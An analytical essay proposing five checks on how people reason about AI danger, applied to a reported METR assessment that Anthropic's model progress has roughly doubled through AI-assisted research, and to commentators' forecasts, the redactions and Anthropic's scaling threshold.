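Preparing for a joint halt helps only if people recognise the danger while they can still act on it. The evidence will probably still be arguable then, so some people will look panicked to others, and some will look complacent. Outsiders can't see anyone's motives, but they can compare what a person says now with what they said and did before. Five checks make the comparison easier.

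1. The observer gives a credence and an action threshold separately.
2. The observer said beforehand what would lower the worry.
3. Somebody fixed the trigger for action before the result came in.
4. The action still makes sense at a sceptic's credence.
5. The observer would defend the implied ratio of costs elsewhere.

The water utility's manager tells her board that an attack is 2 per cent likely and that she would disconnect the pumps at anything above 0.5 per cent. A board member who objects can then dispute either how capable the hackers are or whether a 0.5 per cent risk justifies disconnecting the pumps. Her deputy's post that everyone was finished gave the board no such figures to dispute.

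Someone alarmed by an AI advance might write, before a security test, that a clean result would halve her estimate of the risk. Someone who can't name any result that would reassure them is probably not learning from evidence, because if one result would raise their worry, the opposite result must lower it.

Deciding in advance which results would justify alarm prevents people from choosing them afterwards. If a new model takes ten unrelated tests, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking alarming by luck, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. An if-then commitment sets the trigger in advance, which works as long as nobody rewrites it after seeing the result.

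One can check whether a precaution depends on the worried person's estimate by redoing the calculation with a sceptic's probability. If the manager's calmest colleague puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, disconnecting the pumps is still worthwhile. A precaution that fails this check may still be right, but people will have to agree on the probability before they can agree on the precaution.

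Anyone who acts at a credence of p implies that a miss is at least (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, which is 49 times at 2 per cent. Suppose the manager refuses to spend $100,000 on barriers against a flood that is 5 per cent likely and would do as much harm as an attack. Then she isn't applying the ratio she claims, and perhaps she is more afraid of hackers than of floods. Comparing her decisions fixes a weakness in the asymmetric-loss test, which lets people claim whatever ratio excuses their record of false alarms.

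The same five checks should apply to people who dismiss a warning. The checks test how someone reasons, and a careful reasoner can still have the facts wrong.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is a good case to try them on, because informed people reacted to it so differently. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI itself.

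The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

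Readers have confused several of the ranges around these figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.3 to 3 as the range in which the true figure could lie, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) calls the same range a confidence interval. METR said, more loosely, that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3 than to its central estimate of 2, a statement that appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The 95 per cent interval applies only to the benchmark measure.

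| What the figure describes | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores when models from all developers count | 1.4 |

The last row matters most to a sceptic. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that they are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 probably exaggerates the change.

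The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate.

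METR lists reasons it may be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models changed in real use. Epoch AI, which compiles the original index, had already found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It too warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

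### Trusting a judge whose evidence is hidden

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the missing parts. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

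Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show other companies how to go faster. He promised a company report on the same subject within weeks.

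METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied. Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). In October, it could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing.

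The evaluators have been willing to criticise their host. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It is also mildly reassuring that METR's staff had not expected the large acceleration they reported, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Most of the team changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement among them.

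People whose conclusions go against their own expectations deserve more weight than people whose conclusions confirm them. But Anthropic chose what evidence these people could see, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Faster progress attracts investors, though a company that wanted only to impress them would probably not have withheld the strongest evidence of that progress.

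### Cotra's road from twice to ten times

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

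Cotra's calculation attributes gains in model capability to more computing power for training and to better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply the whole acceleration. Suppose that progress used to be three units a year, two from methods and one from computing power. If progress doubles to six units and computing power still supplies one, methods must supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If each had originally supplied half, methods would have to improve three times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 for the rest of the calculation, to allow for uncertainty.

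Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. She assumes the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiments get no extra computing power, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much work, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

She raises the figure again because researchers find the easy improvements first. Faster progress uses these up sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more work each year. She estimates a speed-up of about tenfold and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. In her subtitle she goes further, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

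| Claim | What it assumes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast | AI caused the whole doubling, and methods supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress | With METR's 80 per cent share, 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| Research work rises 4 to 9 times | Work and experiments matter equally | To make discoveries 2.5 times as fast, 3.7 times the work if work counts for 70 per cent, 21 times if it counts for 30 |
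| The speed-up is now about 10 | Ideas are getting harder to find quickly enough to matter already | It stays nearer 4 to 9 |
| Superintelligence within a year | Each gain in ability brings the next one sooner | Progress continues at a steady faster pace |

The calculation also magnifies any error in the pace of progress it starts from. Under the same assumptions, the pace of 1.4 for all developers implies that research work has risen only about threefold. At the ends of METR's range, a pace of 1.3 implies that it has a little more than doubled, and a pace of 3 implies that it has risen 16 to 25 times.

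In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calculates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relation held at higher speeds, doubling the pace of progress would take a labour speed-up of between five and six times. That is inside Cotra's range of 4 to 9 but well below her final figure.

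Cotra finds support for the tenfold estimate in informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate into equal gains for a company. In May, METR had also doubted what an earlier staff survey could show. The polls therefore add little credibility to the tenfold estimate.

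The compounding step is the least certain and matters most to anyone who fears a sudden loss of control. Suppose that progress now runs at twice the old rate, and that the rate doubles again after each further two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next three doublings would take a year, six months and three months, and the rate would rise without limit within two years. But if each doubling needed twice as much progress as the last, every one would take a year. METR's measurement fits both of these hypothetical cases equally well. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in it. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

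### Sixteen-minute tasks

Naam gives the most detailed reply in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a computer can mark them, while real work is messy. He attributes the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps he found at OpenAI and Google to this difference.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time horizons. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert in the right field may work up to ten times faster, which could reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. Exponential growth would also close any fixed gap quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months.

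Naam's better point is therefore about growth. OpenAI published its first monthly figures in September and updated them in November with a revised method and a longer series. On his account of the update, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen. But staff may also give better models more ambiguous work, which would flatten the curve even if the models were improving quickly. Four months is also too short to establish a trend.

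His evidence bears less directly on Anthropic's pace because it measures work that AI completes alone, whereas METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. A model that can't be trusted with a day's work can still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose her eight-hour day consists of thirty 16-minute tasks. She gives them all to a model, spends three minutes checking each result and redoes the six failed tasks herself. She finishes in 186 minutes, about 2.6 times as fast.

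The same example counts against a tenfold speed-up. Even if checking took no time, redoing one task in five by hand would limit her to five times her old speed. She could go faster only if the model fixed its own failures or failed less often. So the OpenAI figures are consistent with a substantial acceleration but hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are much more reliable than OpenAI's.

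Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the figure for all developers is lower. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending also goes to researchers, data and experiments.

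### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

Anthropic had already set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automated research is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

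The two positions are closer than they sound. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true benchmark ratio exceeds 2 is between 35 and 55 per cent, so nobody can be sure from this measurement whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold.

The wording of the policy could also change the answer. METR compared the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's scores had risen by 10 points a year on average but by 13 in the best stretch, a current pace of 20 would be double the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest rate. The policy also covers overall progress, and METR is much less sure about work that is hard to specify. But the word "expects" makes the threshold easier to reach, because a company meets the condition once it foresees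 a doubled pace, so "may imminently meet" leaves Anthropic little room.

The company's earlier statements make the trigger look less firm. In August it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions can be literally true, but a reader of the public one would not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

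A good early warning should come while the risk is still low, so crossing an early-warning threshold wouldn't show that a catastrophe is close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

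Later evidence suggests that thresholds such as a doubled pace will get harder to use, because they depend on measuring the pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's tests of public models and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Which reactions pass

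Greenblatt most clearly separates his probability estimate from his case for action. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent, and also wrote that society was massively underpreparing for the risks of such systems. A reader can judge each claim separately. Kokotajlo's phrase "scared, sad, and angry" and Mowshowitz's warning that "we are running out of time" include neither a probability nor a threshold for action, although Mowshowitz elsewhere gives his probability that AI will take over AI research in 2027.

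Greenblatt also wrote down in advance what would change his mind. He guessed that AI made labour at Anthropic about 1.55 times as fast. If the true figure were four, he wrote, his median date for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3. METR's estimate now implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly above the 1.75 that he associated with a fourfold labour speed-up. So if he accepts METR's figures, he should shorten his forecasts a great deal, and it would be unfair to call that panic.

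Mowshowitz says the report changed his view only a little, which is coherent provided an estimate of 1.2 would have made him less worried. But he is too harsh on people whose views changed a lot. Someone who had given a doubled pace a 20 per cent chance could reasonably change their view a lot when trained evaluators reported one, and 20 per cent may have been a sensible probability given what was publicly known in September.

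The clearest over-reading is to repeat "superintelligence within a year" without the words "if" and "naive". The evidence so far can't support that forecast, which depends on a feedback loop that METR did not measure and on an analysis of bottlenecks that outsiders can't see. Saying flatly that Anthropic has crossed its threshold is a smaller over-reading. Naam also goes too far, in the other direction, when he writes that all the optimistic charts are wrong about the real world. His data come from two other companies and describe unaided work by AI. A sceptic who concluded from them that Anthropic's research has not accelerated would go further than Naam, who accepts that it has.

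For most people, the useful question is which precautions are worth taking even at the low probability a sceptic would assign to the danger. Suppose that showing the unredacted report to officials bound to secrecy would cost $20 million, mostly through the risk of leaks, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if research really is running away. Showing it to them is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 per cent. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Naam, who is not alarmed, calls the redactions irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete in publishing such data. Both want more disclosure although they disagree about almost everything else, which suggests that the demand doesn't depend on an inflated estimate of the risk.

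A halt fails the same check. If stopping work at all the leading companies for six months would cost $50 billion and prevent $500 billion of harm, it is worthwhile only if the probability of that harm exceeds 10 per cent. Greenblatt's earlier estimate of 6 per cent was below that, and it was the probability of powerful AI, not of harm. Someone who put the probability of harm at 30 per cent would reasonably want the halt and would not necessarily be biased. But they should explain their estimate to others, and the best reasons for it may be in the redacted pages.

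Another test is whether people weigh a missed disaster against a needless halt in the same way across cases. Someone who wants a halt at a 10 per cent chance of disaster implies that a missed disaster is at least nine times as bad as a needless halt, and should be willing to apply the same ratio to dangerous research on viruses, for example. The test also applies to Anthropic. McCandlish thinks helping other developers go faster would increase the risk enough to justify hiding the evidence from the public. Anthropic should then expect its own doubled pace to increase the risk too, unless it believes it is much more careful than its rivals. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that concern. The company could show that it applies the same weighting to itself by slowing its own research at the threshold it wrote, or by letting independent reviewers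 publish how much riskier they think the faster pace has made its work.
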